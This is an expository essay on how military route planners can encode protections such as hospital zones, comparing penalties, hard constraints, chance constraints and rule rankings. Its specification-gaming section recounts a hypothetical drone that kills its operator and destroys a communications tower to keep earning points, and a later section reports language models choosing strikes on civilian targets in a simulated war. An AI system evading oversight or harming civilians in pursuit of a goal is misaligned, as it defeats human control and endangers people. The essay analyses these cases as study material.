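Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause unintended harm, call the underlying problem "side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, is an early statement of it and gives the example of a robot that is told to move somewhere and may break a vase in its way. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, quotes the remedy from Amodei and colleagues, which is that a designer who formalises "perform task X" should often have formalised "perform task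 X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Klassen and colleagues extend the point to symbolic planners, which are programs that describe the world as a list of facts and search for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The researchers define a side effect as any change in the real world that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The definition also covers harmless changes, such as tyre tracks in mud.

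Most of the reasons they give for incomplete goals have a counterpart in routing. The person who sets the goal may not realise that the harm is possible, like a logistics officer new to the sector who has not heard of the zone. Someone who knows about the zone may not know that the software has a field for closed areas, or may expect the software to apply common sense as a human driver would. In all these cases the planner could have represented the zone if somebody had entered it. The problem is harder to fix when the planner's model cannot represent the harm. If its map records only slope, surface and threats, an instruction about hospitals cannot affect the search until engineers add hospitals to the map.

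Klassen and colleagues expect such gaps to become more common as planners learn their models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal by hand, the two usually fit together, because writing the model forces that person to think about the situation. In military routing, different people already do these jobs. Engineers build the planner, a mapping agency supplies the terrain, intelligence staff supply the threats, and an officer enters the destination. The legal adviser who knows the terms of the hospital agreement may never see any of their work.

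Some planners can avoid side effects that the goal does not mention. Klassen and colleagues describe a test domain in which a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The stated goal mentions only the factory. A planner that also minimises the number of goals the truck makes unreachable for the animals can have the truck clean up some of the oil. This works because the researchers wrote oil contamination and its effect on the animals into the model by hand.

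A similar method could detect a convoy that blocks the only road to an emergency entrance, since ambulances could no longer reach the hospital. It would probably miss a convoy that drives through an agreed zone at night on an empty road, because the convoy makes nobody's goal unreachable and leaves the zone as it was before. The draft agreement forbids transit itself, so the convoy would still breach it.

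Klassen and colleagues also discuss planners that offer several different plans and let the user choose. An officer who knew about the zone could then reject route A in favour of B, even though the planner had no data on the zone. This works only if the officer knows about the zone and has time to compare routes, and a headquarters that plans dozens of trips a day may not have that time.

### Specification gaming and the "rogue drone"

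People often confuse omission with specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose engineers train a driving policy with a reward for every waypoint it reaches. A policy that shuttles between two waypoints can collect more reward than one that delivers the ammunition, so a high score doesn't reliably indicate a delivery. In the convoy example, the score is accurate, because Route A does take 40 minutes, the risk is 2 per cent, and the ammunition arrives. Engineers could fix the driving policy by measuring deliveries properly, but measuring time or risk better would not keep the convoy out of the hospital zone.

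A route can still cross a protected zone if the rule against it is badly encoded. For example, if the software checks only the waypoints, a route that crosses the zone between two of them complies with the rule as written.

The best-known story about a military system gaming its goal is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator withheld permission to fire, the drone killed the operator. After further training penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported that the Air Force had run this simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a "thought experiment", and that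 the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but as a hypothetical it illustrates how patching can fail. The designers in the story penalised one harmful way to score points but did not think to penalise another, attacking the tower.

### Hidden constraints

Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, call a constraint "known" if the problem formulation states it explicitly, and "hidden" if the solver has no explicit knowledge of it. They list "unspecified" and "forgotten" among the other names for hidden constraints. A typical example is a simulation that takes the logarithm of x. If nobody has told the solver that x must be positive, it may try −1 and crash the simulation.

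The crash is useful because it shows that something is wrong. Le Digabel and Wild note that a violation of a hidden constraint may also go unnoticed, but in their taxonomy they mostly assume that a violation produces some signal. They place hidden constraints among those that a solution must satisfy for the simulation to give meaningful results, because otherwise nobody could detect a violation. An omitted hospital zone does not fit this description, because a planner that sends a convoy through the zone still returns a normal route with a correct travel time.

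The taxonomy also shows that the rule would have been easy to include. Software can measure how far a route goes into the zone, check this from the map before running any simulation, and still compute a meaningful objective value for a route that breaks the rule. Once somebody states the rule, it falls into the most ordinary of the nine classes, which Le Digabel and Wild associate with classical optimisation. They call such constraints "relaxable" in a mathematical sense, which does not mean that the law permits exceptions.

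Missing rules are also hard to find by testing. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined optimisation models that language models had written from plain-language descriptions. Thirteen systems each attempted 484 problems, and experts checked all 6,292 results. Developers usually test such a model by checking whether its best value matches a reference answer. Depending on the system, up to 31.1 per cent of the results that passed this test still contained a structural error. That figure covers errors of every kind, including wrong variables and faulty code. The experts found constraint errors in 571 of the 6,292 results, or about 9 per cent.

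A model that omits a constraint can still match the reference answer, because a constraint changes the result only when it rules out the route or plan that would otherwise be best. Suppose engineers test a convoy planner on a map where the hospital zone lies far from every good road. The planner returns the same route at the same cost with or without the zone, so it passes the test even if the zone was left out. If the zone lies across the best road, a planner without the constraint sends the convoy through it, and the cost falls from 75 to 50.

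Li and colleagues' catalogue of errors includes missing implicit rules, which are rules assumed but not stated in a problem description. According to the entry, these omissions can go unnoticed because the objective value still looks good. Experts wrote this as part of a definition, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often it happens, but the inequality above gives a reason to expect it.

Automated review helps only partly. Li and colleagues built a system of several language-model agents that checks each optimisation model against the original description. On real errors in constraints it reached an F1 score of 0.58, against 0.50 for a single agent. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The system also can't catch a missing rule unless the description states or implies it. If the description of the convoy task doesn't mention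 or imply a hospital zone, a model without the zone still matches the description.

### What published military planners minimise

Few military route planners have published objectives, but the available ones show that an objective can treat danger in detail and still leave out a lot. The three modes of ARGUS weigh or cap only travel time and risk, and none has a term for civilians, hospitals, cultural property or neutral territory. The operator loads files of terrain, obstacles and threats.

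An operator could probably still enforce a hospital zone by loading it as an obstacle, because ARGUS creates no link across an obstacle, though Soares and Grilo do not describe this use. Giving the zone's cells a very high value for the consequences of detection would not protect its undefended middle, where the probability of detection is zero and the product of the two is therefore also zero.

Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, trained a simulated reconnaissance drone to reach a target area without being caught by five enemy drones. Its reward has the following parts:

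| Part of the reward | When the drone receives it |
|---|---|
| Progress | It moves closer to the target, with a bonus on arrival |
| Threat penalty | It enters an enemy's detection range |
| Boundary penalty | It leaves the mission airspace |
| Failure penalty | It stays under attack for too long |

The boundary penalty could protect a neutral neighbour if a planner drew the mission airspace along the border, but it does not protect a hospital inside that airspace. The drone's inputs are its own position and speed, the location of the target, and the positions and speeds of its enemies. If training had penalised flight over one fixed zone, the policy could have learned to avoid those coordinates. It has no input that could represent a zone created after training.

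The design also shows how a protective term could be in the software and still fail. Fu and Yang divide control among three specialised policies, and the one with the strongest preference chooses the next move. They train the navigation policy only on the progress reward, without the threat penalties. That policy made most of the decisions during training because the drone spends most of its time cruising. If an engineer added a hospital penalty to the total reward but not to the navigation policy's share of it, that policy would keep choosing moves as if the hospital were not there.

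In 50 test runs the full system reached the target 88 per cent of the time and was exposed to the enemy an average of 0.24 times per run. Neither measure covers what the drone flew over. Klassen and colleagues similarly criticise standard planning benchmarks, in which the stated goal is assumed to be complete, so a missing goal cannot be detected.

The designs of ARGUS and the simulated drone show that a planner can model enemy sensors in fine detail yet contain no information about protected places. ARGUS is only a prototype, and the drone exists only in simulation, so neither is evidence of what fielded systems contain. Researchers who publish a new search method tend to leave out anything the method does not need, and an armed force might add closed areas before using it. The objectives of fielded planners are mostly secret or proprietary.

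### Can protection arrive without anyone encoding it?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a rule affects the route only if somebody puts it into J or R. A critic could reply that protection sometimes has other sources, such as a cost term that happens to correlate with it, human behaviour in the training data, or a language model's prior training on the laws of war.

A planner may follow a rule it was not given because other costs happen to favour the same route. Slow traffic around a hospital, for example, may make the planner avoid it. In the convoy example, route A no longer has the lowest cost once something adds more than 25 to it, such as a delay of 26 minutes or a rise of six percentage points in the probability of loss. The convoy would then take route B and obey the agreement, although the planner still has no data on the zone. But the delay may disappear at night,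 which would make A the lowest-cost route again. This kind of protection lasts only while other costs keep the planner out of the zone, and if the zone is undefended, the risk term favours routes through it.

A policy that learns from the records of human drivers may copy their habit of avoiding a hospital, but those records don't include a zone agreed last week. Operators can correct a plan, but their correction may not reveal the missing rule. *TACIT* (2026) gives the example of a small factory where an optimiser proposes to assemble three machines without making any motors. A manager corrects the plan to two motors and two machines. The missing rule is that there must be at least as many motors as machines, but many other constraints, or different numbers in the objective, would also make the corrected plan the best one.

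The same ambiguity would arise if an officer repeatedly replaced route A with route B. The software might infer that the road on route A is slower than the map shows, and raise its estimated travel time. It would then choose B, which would keep the convoy out of the zone while the zone stayed where it was. If the parties moved the zone to route B, the software would send the convoy into it, because it had learned to avoid route A rather than the zone.

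The objection is most serious for language models, because their training data includes the Geneva Conventions and a great deal of commentary on them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests this form of the objection, though with strikes rather than routes. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, each played all six countries in a simulated air war. On each of 14 days, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital, a school and a refugee camp. The instructions were to treat decisions as if real lives were at stake, but they did not mention the law.

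All three models attacked civilian targets in some of their 30 runs. Gemini did so in 16.7 per cent of them, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in 66.7 per cent. They averaged 0.90, 1.50 and 3.47 such strikes per run respectively. Across all runs, the share of days with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four days of the war to 25.3 per cent in the last five.

These numbers partly support the objection. Six countries taking three actions a day would take 252 actions in a run. Five of the 29 actions other than sending messages were strikes on civilians, so random choice would have produced about 43 such strikes. The models chose far fewer, even though nobody had given them a rule. Some of that restraint may reflect strategy, since bombing a refugee camp seldom helps to win an air war, but the models' training probably contributed too. However, a lower rate of violations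 is not enough to satisfy a ban without exceptions.

Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half of the actions on the list were strikes. The models are also old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than routing in one respect, because the list labelled each civilian target and described the harm a strike would do. A request for the fastest road from a depot to a forward position contains no such label.

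Drinkall also describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, which gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. To refuse, a model must recognise a violation stated in the order. A model might well refuse an explicit order to send ammunition through a hospital zone, but a request for the fastest route states no violation, even if that route crosses the zone.

An agent can know from general knowledge that military transport must stay out of agreed hospital zones, but not that the parties agreed yesterday to place one across the northern road. A capable agent could ask whether any zones are in force, or look them up in a register if it has access to one. It would still have to encode the rule by passing the answer to the optimiser as a constraint.

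This last step is itself a weak point. *OPT-Engine* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models turn written problems into optimisation models, found that accuracy held up well when the wording grew more complex or the objective changed, but fell substantially when the problem included even simple extra constraints. The suggested explanation is that the models fall back on familiar textbook versions of a problem. The textbook version of the shortest-path problem does not include a hospital zone. The benchmark states its constraints explicitly, so it does not measure how often a model would add an unstated one.

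## Should a protection be an objective, a penalty or a hard constraint?

The answer depends partly on what "objective" means. In a broad sense, an objective is anything that affects how the planner ranks routes. A hard constraint is then an objective too. The planner minimises

J(r) + ∞ · z(r),

where z(r) again marks entry into the hospital zone, so every route through the zone costs infinity and every other route keeps its ordinary cost. In the narrow sense, an objective is something the planner trades against other things, as it trades minutes against the risk of loss.

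People who say that a protection must be an objective may mean it in a broad or a narrow sense. In the broad sense, the rule only has to affect the ranking of routes in some way. In the narrow sense, the protection has a finite weight, and the planner will choose a route through the protected zone whenever doing so saves more than that weight. The narrow sense does not fit an absolute ban, because no saving can outweigh one.

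### How large must a penalty be?

In the convoy example, route A runs through the hospital zone and costs 50, while the lawful routes B and C cost 75 and 85. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty of 30 for entering the zone. Route A now costs 80, so the planner chooses B. Then the enemy moves drone teams towards routes B and C. The probability of loss rises from 4 to 10 per cent on B and from 3 to 8 per cent on C, and each percentage point still adds 5 to a route's cost.

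| Route | No penalty | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 30, new threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (through the zone) | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 105 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 110 |

The planner goes back to route A, although nobody has touched the zone, the rule or the penalty.

To find a penalty that would have held, let L be the lowest cost of any lawful route and U the lowest cost, before the penalty, of any route through the zone. The planner stays out of the zone if L < U + p, which means

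p > L − U.

The right-hand side is 25 before the threats change and 55 afterwards. Engineers set p in advance, so it must exceed the largest value of L − U in any situation the planner will meet, which is the most that a violation could save.

Engineers can sometimes bound that saving without knowing the threats. A probability of loss cannot exceed 1, so the risk term in this example never exceeds 500. If the software also rejects routes longer than 180 minutes, time and risk add up to between 0 and 680 for every remaining route. A penalty above 680 therefore keeps the convoy out of the zone as long as a lawful route remains. Shehadeh and Kůdela's penalty of 10,000 for crossing a threat rests on similar reasoning.

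The bound holds only for the settings used to calculate it. If an officer raises the weight on risk from 500 to 2,000 to protect the vehicles, the bound rises to 2,180. A penalty of 700 then no longer guarantees the hospital's protection, even though the officer changed a setting unrelated to hospitals.

An enormous penalty avoids this but can cause numerical trouble. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (2026) calls choosing the penalty's size the "Big-M problem" and notes that an exact solver's running time and required precision depend on that size. With a penalty of 10¹⁷, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish between two penalised routes whose other costs total 75 and 80.

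A penalty that grows with the size of the violation needs a different test. *A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) derives one for problems with yes-or-no choices. The weight must exceed the largest saving divided by the size of the violation, measured as a squared distance, so for the same saving, a smaller violation needs a larger weight. For example, if the penalty is 30 minutes for each kilometre inside the hospital zone, a convoy that crosses 100 metres of its corner incurs only 3 minutes, and a short cut that saves 4 minutes is still worthwhile. A ban on entry calls for a fixed penalty that applies from the first metre.

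### Exact penalties

Mathematicians call a penalty "exact" if the planner finds the same best route with it as with the hard constraint. For a finite list of routes, any fixed penalty above L − U is exact. When the planner can shift a path continuously, as trajectory software can, exactness also depends on the shape of the penalty.

Suppose that moving a flight path x metres into a zone saves 0.01 minutes per metre. With a quadratic penalty, the change in cost is

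−0.01x + px²,

which is lowest at x = 0.01/(2p). For p = 0.001 the path goes 5 metres into the zone. A tenfold increase in p reduces this to half a metre, but no finite p reduces it to zero. With a linear penalty, the change is −0.01x + px, and the path stays out as soon as p exceeds 0.01. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the general result. Smooth penalties such as quadratics typically need an infinite weight to be exact. A finite weight can be exact only for certain penalties with a sharp corner at the boundary, and only under further conditions.

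The figure of 0.01 is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best cost would fall if the constraint were relaxed slightly. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) restates a standard theorem that a linear penalty preserves the solution of the constrained problem if its weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. But the multiplier depends on the terrain and threats in each problem. *Computing Binary Integer Programming via A New Exact Penalty Function* (2025) notes that in the traditional theory the threshold for the weight typically depends on the solution of the original problem. An engineer may therefore have to solve the problem with the hard constraint to find a penalty that can replace it, and solve it again whenever the enemy moves.

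A single weight can in principle cover every situation. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives a condition that takes the largest multiplier over all the states a system might be in, but describes this as not straightforward to compute. With an exact penalty, according to the paper, violations occur only if no solution satisfies the hard constraints. A planner with an exact penalty therefore still routes the convoy through the zone when every lawful road is closed.

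Some planners use a cruder method that charges for a quantity itself instead of the excess over a limit. Suppose an order caps the time a convoy may spend inside a town at 10 minutes, and three routes are available:

| Route | Total minutes | Minutes in town | Cost at c per town minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 20 | 40 + 20c |
| Q | 52 | 10 | 52 + 10c |
| R | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Route Q is the fastest that obeys the order. It beats P only if c is above 1.2 and beats R only if c is below 0.8, so no value of c makes the planner choose it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same kind of failure occurs in a smooth mathematical example and argue that engineers should not use this method for non-negotiable requirements. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations. In the route example, a penalty above 1.2 on each town minute beyond the tenth makes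 the planner choose Q.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a constraint makes people easier to hold to account. Others can check a stated limit, and anyone who loosens it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight can loosen the requirement just as much but look like routine tuning. For example, an engineer who cuts the hospital zone's penalty from 60 to 30 changes when convoys will enter the zone, but the change log may show only a new parameter value.

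### Removing forbidden links

Deleting links avoids having to set a penalty for crossing the zone. The software lays the zone's boundary over the graph and adds a margin for the width of the column and errors in the map. It then tests the whole of each link, not just its end points, and deletes any link that crosses the enlarged boundary. The planner searches the remaining links as before. Route A is no longer in the graph, so the planner can't choose it, however great the threats elsewhere. It returns B at 75, or at 105 once the threats change.

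If the parties reserve a road for aid trucks at certain hours, the planner also has to track when the convoy would reach each link, and remove the road only if the convoy would be on it during those hours. The repair routine needs the same restrictions.

Staff can still show the commander how much the rule affects the route by running the planner with and without the zone and comparing the totals. The difference may persuade the commander to ask for a new agreement or to clear one of the lawful roads, but even a large difference does not allow the software to choose a route through the zone.

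Deleting a forbidden link from the graph gives the same result as assigning it an infinite penalty, as long as a lawful route exists. When none exists, some optimisers still return the best candidate they have found, with an infinite penalty attached, and a program that doesn't check the penalty may pass that route on. If the forbidden links have been deleted, the search cannot construct such a route.

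### Capping the probability of entry

A vehicle does not follow its planned path exactly. Wind pushes drones sideways, and jamming degrades satellite navigation. Engineers often describe the resulting error with a normal distribution, which never falls to zero, so in theory every flight has some tiny chance of entering a protected zone. If the penalty for entry is infinite, every flight has an infinite expected penalty and the planner cannot rank them. A hard constraint on the planned path avoids this problem but does not limit how often the vehicle strays.

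A chance constraint supplies that limit by capping the probability of a violation:

P(the vehicle enters the zone) ≤ ξ.

Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, describe how to turn such a cap into something a path planner can compute. The cap covers the whole route, which makes it hard to calculate directly. Boole's inequality helps, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The planner can therefore give each checkpoint a share of the allowed risk, provided that the shares add up to no more than ξ. For normally distributed errors, each share then converts into a distance:

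margin = (standard deviation of the error) × Φ⁻¹(1 − share),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a drone's sideways error has a standard deviation of 20 metres, and it flies past a straight stretch of the zone's boundary with an allowed risk of 1 per cent. If the planner splits that risk equally among ten checkpoints, each gets 0.1 per cent and needs a margin of 62 metres. If only two checkpoints are close enough to the boundary to matter, the planner can give each of those 0.5 per cent, which reduces the margin to 52 metres. A fixed split often produces overcautious plans, so Marques Barbosa and Löfberg let the optimiser choose the shares along with the path.

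Worst-case planning, by contrast, guarantees compliance under every disturbance within stated bounds, but it can be too conservative and may leave no feasible path. For example, a force that doubles every margin because of jamming could rule out the only valley between two zones.

A cap on the total probability of entry also permits plans that include deliberate entry. For example, the plan "take route B, and if the bridge is down, cut through the zone" satisfies a 5 per cent cap if the bridge has a 4 per cent chance of being down. Engineers can prevent this by applying a hard constraint to every branch of the plan and reserving the chance constraint for navigation error. Somebody still has to choose ξ, because the treaty rules on movement don't specify a permitted probability.

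### Limits on the average

The difference between a limit and a ban is greater in reinforcement learning. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget. If each crossing of the hospital zone has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05 per mission, a policy that crosses the zone once every twenty missions meets the limit exactly, yet averages 50 crossings per 1,000 missions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this standard definition of safety and states that it does not guarantee safety for every individual trajectory.

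A common method adds a penalty to the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The weight rises while average violations exceed the allowed limit and falls while they are below it. If crossing the zone saves time, training therefore tends to produce a policy that crosses it as much as the limit allows, rather than one that avoids it.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far a policy can exceed a cost budget in its worst episodes while meeting it on average. In their example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its cost in the worst ten episodes is four times the budget. They then evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with hazards, using that budget and 100 test episodes for each policy.

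None of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget. The average cost of those episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight combinations, the average across all episodes also exceeded the budget. The ninth had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139, and it earned a reward of only 2.9 on a task where the best algorithms earned about 25.

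Stricter training did not help on the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints, including some that targeted the worst episodes directly. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept a good reward. They tentatively suggest that training succeeds when a policy can often be safe and productive in the same episode. A hospital zone across the best road resembles the navigation tasks more than the running ones, although these are toy environments and each result comes from one to four training runs.

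*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which caps the probability that a whole trajectory exceeds its budget. If the budget is zero crossings and the allowed probability is 1 per cent, at most one mission in a hundred may include a crossing. The policy may also need to account for what has already happened on the mission, because the rule covers the whole trajectory.

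An engineer could set the allowed average number of crossings to zero. Formally, this is a hard constraint, because the average is zero only if no crossing ever occurs. But it is difficult to show that a trained policy meets it. After 300 trial missions without a crossing, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For a zone with known boundaries, it is easier to use a shield, which blocks forbidden moves from outside the policy.

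### Ranking the rules

Lexicographic ordering removes the exchange rate between a protection and the mission. It works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Each route gets a list of scores with the most important rule first. After the threats change, the convoy's routes score

A = (1, 50), B = (0, 105), C = (0, 110),

where the first number records entry into the zone and the second is J. Route B wins. Route A would still lose if B cost 10,000.

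The usual way to compute such a ranking is to minimise violations of the top rule, hold that result fixed, then minimise violations of the next rule, and so on. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, developed a faster method for cars that cannot obey every traffic rule at once. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The car should avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order. The planner scores violations in whole numbers, from 0 to 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for lack of progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane, and combines them into one total:

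32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

A car that leaves the lane briefly to overtake scores (0, 1, 1), or 5 in total. One that keeps to the lane but makes little progress scores (0, 5, 0), or 20, and one that collides scores (1, 4, 0), or 48. A collision adds 32 and the two lower rules together can add at most 27, so they can never outweigh it. The collision penalty is finite, but it provably exceeds the largest possible reduction in the other penalties because the method caps them.

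The full test used 12 ranked rules, with physical limits and collisions at the top and the schedule at the bottom. Halder and colleagues wrote them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. The usual step-by-step method failed to find a solution in 51.3 per cent of the 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. In the rest, both methods produced trajectories of nearly identical quality, but the step-by-step method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the single-total method.

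The high failure rate reflects the search method more than the roads. Both methods generated sample trajectories, but the step-by-step version discarded any sample that did worse on a higher-ranked rule, and in many cases none remained. The faster method cannot guarantee the best trajectory either. The rival solvers that Halder and colleagues ran found a better one in roughly 7 to 26 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the solver. In a military planner of this kind, a reported violation could therefore mean that the search had missed a lawful route. A planner on a road graph can avoid this problem, because forbidden links and link costs both add up along a route and Dijkstra's algorithm can compare the resulting lists of totals directly.

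Strict ranking can also let trivial differences decide the outcome. If one trajectory violates the top rule by 3.005 units and another by 3.006, the first ranks higher however badly it does on everything else. Halder and colleagues group violations into bands so that such pairs tie on that rule. The bands can reverse the order of two trajectories that do differ, but finer bands reduce this problem. A ban on entry needs only two bands, inside and outside.

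A rulebook is a looser form of ranking in which some rules can have equal rank and others can be left unranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks to plans whose outcome is uncertain. Each rule measures how serious a violation is, and the designer chooses how to summarise the uncertainty (for example, by the average, the worst case or a percentile) and how much to tolerate. Anything below the tolerance counts as no violation.

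Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Impact speed squared | Effect on lower-ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Slows traffic |
| Brake hard | 0 | – | Slows traffic, jolts passengers |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0 | – | Breaks lane keeping |

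Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Avoiding a collision is always the top rule, but the best manoeuvre depends on how the designer measures collision risk. If a 0.1 per cent chance of collision is acceptable, the car should keep its speed. Otherwise, it should brake hard or move sideways, depending on the tolerance for leaving its lane position. If the designer looks only at the worst case and tolerates a squared impact speed of 175 but not 225, the car should slow gently.

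Ranking a protection first is therefore not enough. A force could rank avoiding the hospital zone above everything else but judge compliance by the 95th percentile of crossings per mission. A policy that crosses the zone on one mission in twenty would pass, because its 95th percentile is zero.

Leaving rules unranked is useful when nobody has the authority to rank them. If one road exposes a crowded market and another exposes a water plant, and no commander has decided which matters more, a planner using the rulebook can return both routes and leave the choice to an officer.

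### When no lawful route exists

Suppose a flood closes routes B and C. With the zone's links deleted, the planner finds no route. With a penalty of 30, it returns route A at a cost of 80, and it returns A even with a penalty of a million. A lexicographic planner also returns A, because A's list, (1, 50), is now the best available.

For many engineering limits, designers want the software to break a constraint when it cannot meet them all. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* describes the common practice of dividing constraints into hard and soft and penalising violations of the soft ones, so that the controller meets every constraint "if indeed possible". A car stuck behind a breakdown, for example, should normally cross the lane marking when the way is clear. But a ban without exceptions still applies when the other roads are flooded. A force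 that has sent ammunition through an agreed hospital zone cannot defend itself by showing that its software broke as few rules as possible.

It also had the lawful choice of not sending the convoy. Route planners usually leave that choice out because they require every solution to reach the goal. Engineers can add a "do not go" option with a penalty for the missed delivery, say 400. With that option, a solution that satisfies the ban always exists before departure. In a ranked system, delivery has to rank below the ban. Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in the lane, which suits a lane marking but would be the wrong order for a hospital zone.

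Vehicles already on the move are harder to plan for. A ground convoy can often halt, though halting under fire may get people killed. A drone has to land before its battery runs out, so its planner should accept a waypoint only if the drone can reach a lawful landing site from there. Sometimes a violation has already begun, as when the parties create a zone around a road while a robot is on it. Deleting every link in the zone would strand the robot, so the sensible plan is to leave by the shortest route while someone informs the other party. Minimising the violation is useful here because no available action avoids it.

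Halder and colleagues recommend that a planner commit a deliberate violation only if an operator or an automated verification system approves it. Without approval, the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. In military use, the person who approves must also have the legal power to do so. Nobody on the convoy's side can authorise breaking an absolute ban, so the screen should show that no lawful route exists and offer no way to approve an unlawful one. The commander can wait, change the destination, repair a road or, for a hospital zone, ask the other party to amend the agreement.

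These options may be slow, and soldiers at the forward position may run short of ammunition in the meantime. The hard constraint creates this risk, which states accepted when they adopted bans with no exception for urgency.

### Which form suits which rule?

Each type of limit on movement calls for a different treatment:

| Rule | Form in the planner | If no route complies |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban (neutral land, agreed hospital zone) | Deleted links, with a margin for navigation error | Do not go |
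| Ban with exceptions (specially protected cultural centre) | Deleted links that only the authorised officer can restore, for a limited time | Refer to that officer |
| Commander's order (500 metres from hospitals) | Hard constraint, or a rule ranked above time and risk | Refer to the commander |
| Duty that needs judgement (constant care) | Penalty that grows with the expected harm, with a cap if the commander sets one | An officer weighs the alternatives |

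Penalties are easiest to justify for the duty of constant care. The column described earlier can drive through a crowded market in 22 minutes or around the town in 25. A penalty of 5 for the danger to people in the market raises that route's score to 27, so the planner chooses the longer road. If the enemy mines the longer road and adds two percentage points to the probability of loss, its score rises to 35 and the planner switches to the market. An officer might well make the same decision. A hard constraint against crowded streets would send the column over the mines, and in a large city it might leave no route at all.

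In this planner, the penalty of 5 equals one percentage point of risk to the convoy. The law does not specify that number, so whoever sets it decides how to trade danger to civilians against danger to soldiers. A commander should make that decision openly rather than leave it to an engineer tuning the software. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may be the better choice for soft preferences and for one aim among several, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

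Penalties also help with doubtful information. Suppose an informant reports that displaced families are sheltering in a school, and intelligence staff put the chance that this is true at 30 per cent. Deleting the streets around every such report could close a whole town. If the full penalty for passing an occupied shelter is 40, the planner can apply 30 per cent of it, or 12, and take another road when the detour adds less than that to the route's score. This reduction is not appropriate for an agreed zone. If staff are only 30 per cent sure that a road lies inside one, they should keep the road closed until someone has checked the agreement.

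A planner can use a hard constraint and a penalty at the same site. It can delete every link inside the hospital zone and add a penalty of 2 minutes for each kilometre driven within 500 metres of the boundary. The deleted links keep trucks out of the zone whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is too low, trucks pass closer to the hospital than the commander would like, and if it is too high, they lose time on detours.

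## Can legal protections be written as rules and maps that a planner can use?

A planner needs a hospital zone's coordinates, the kinds of traffic the ban covers and the times it applies before it can delete the zone's roads from its graph. Treaties and agreements give these in words, if at all. Lawyers and engineers who turn the words into data must settle questions the text leaves open, and the planner then applies their answers as strictly as the treaty's own terms.

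### From treaty text to a formula

Suppose two parties to a conflict adopt the draft hospital-zone agreement unamended. The agreement bans moving military personnel or material along the zone's roads. The parties describe the zone as the land between a river, a railway and a ring road, and a headquarters has to enter that zone into a planner for supply robots.

The staff start by drawing a polygon. They have to decide whether the ring road belongs to the zone or only marks its edge, since the description fits both readings. They also have to decide whether to close the whole area. The ban covers the lines of communication that the zone possesses, which may not include a provincial highway that runs through it, and it does not mention open fields. Closing everything inside the polygon, including the ring road, is cautious but stricter than the text requires.

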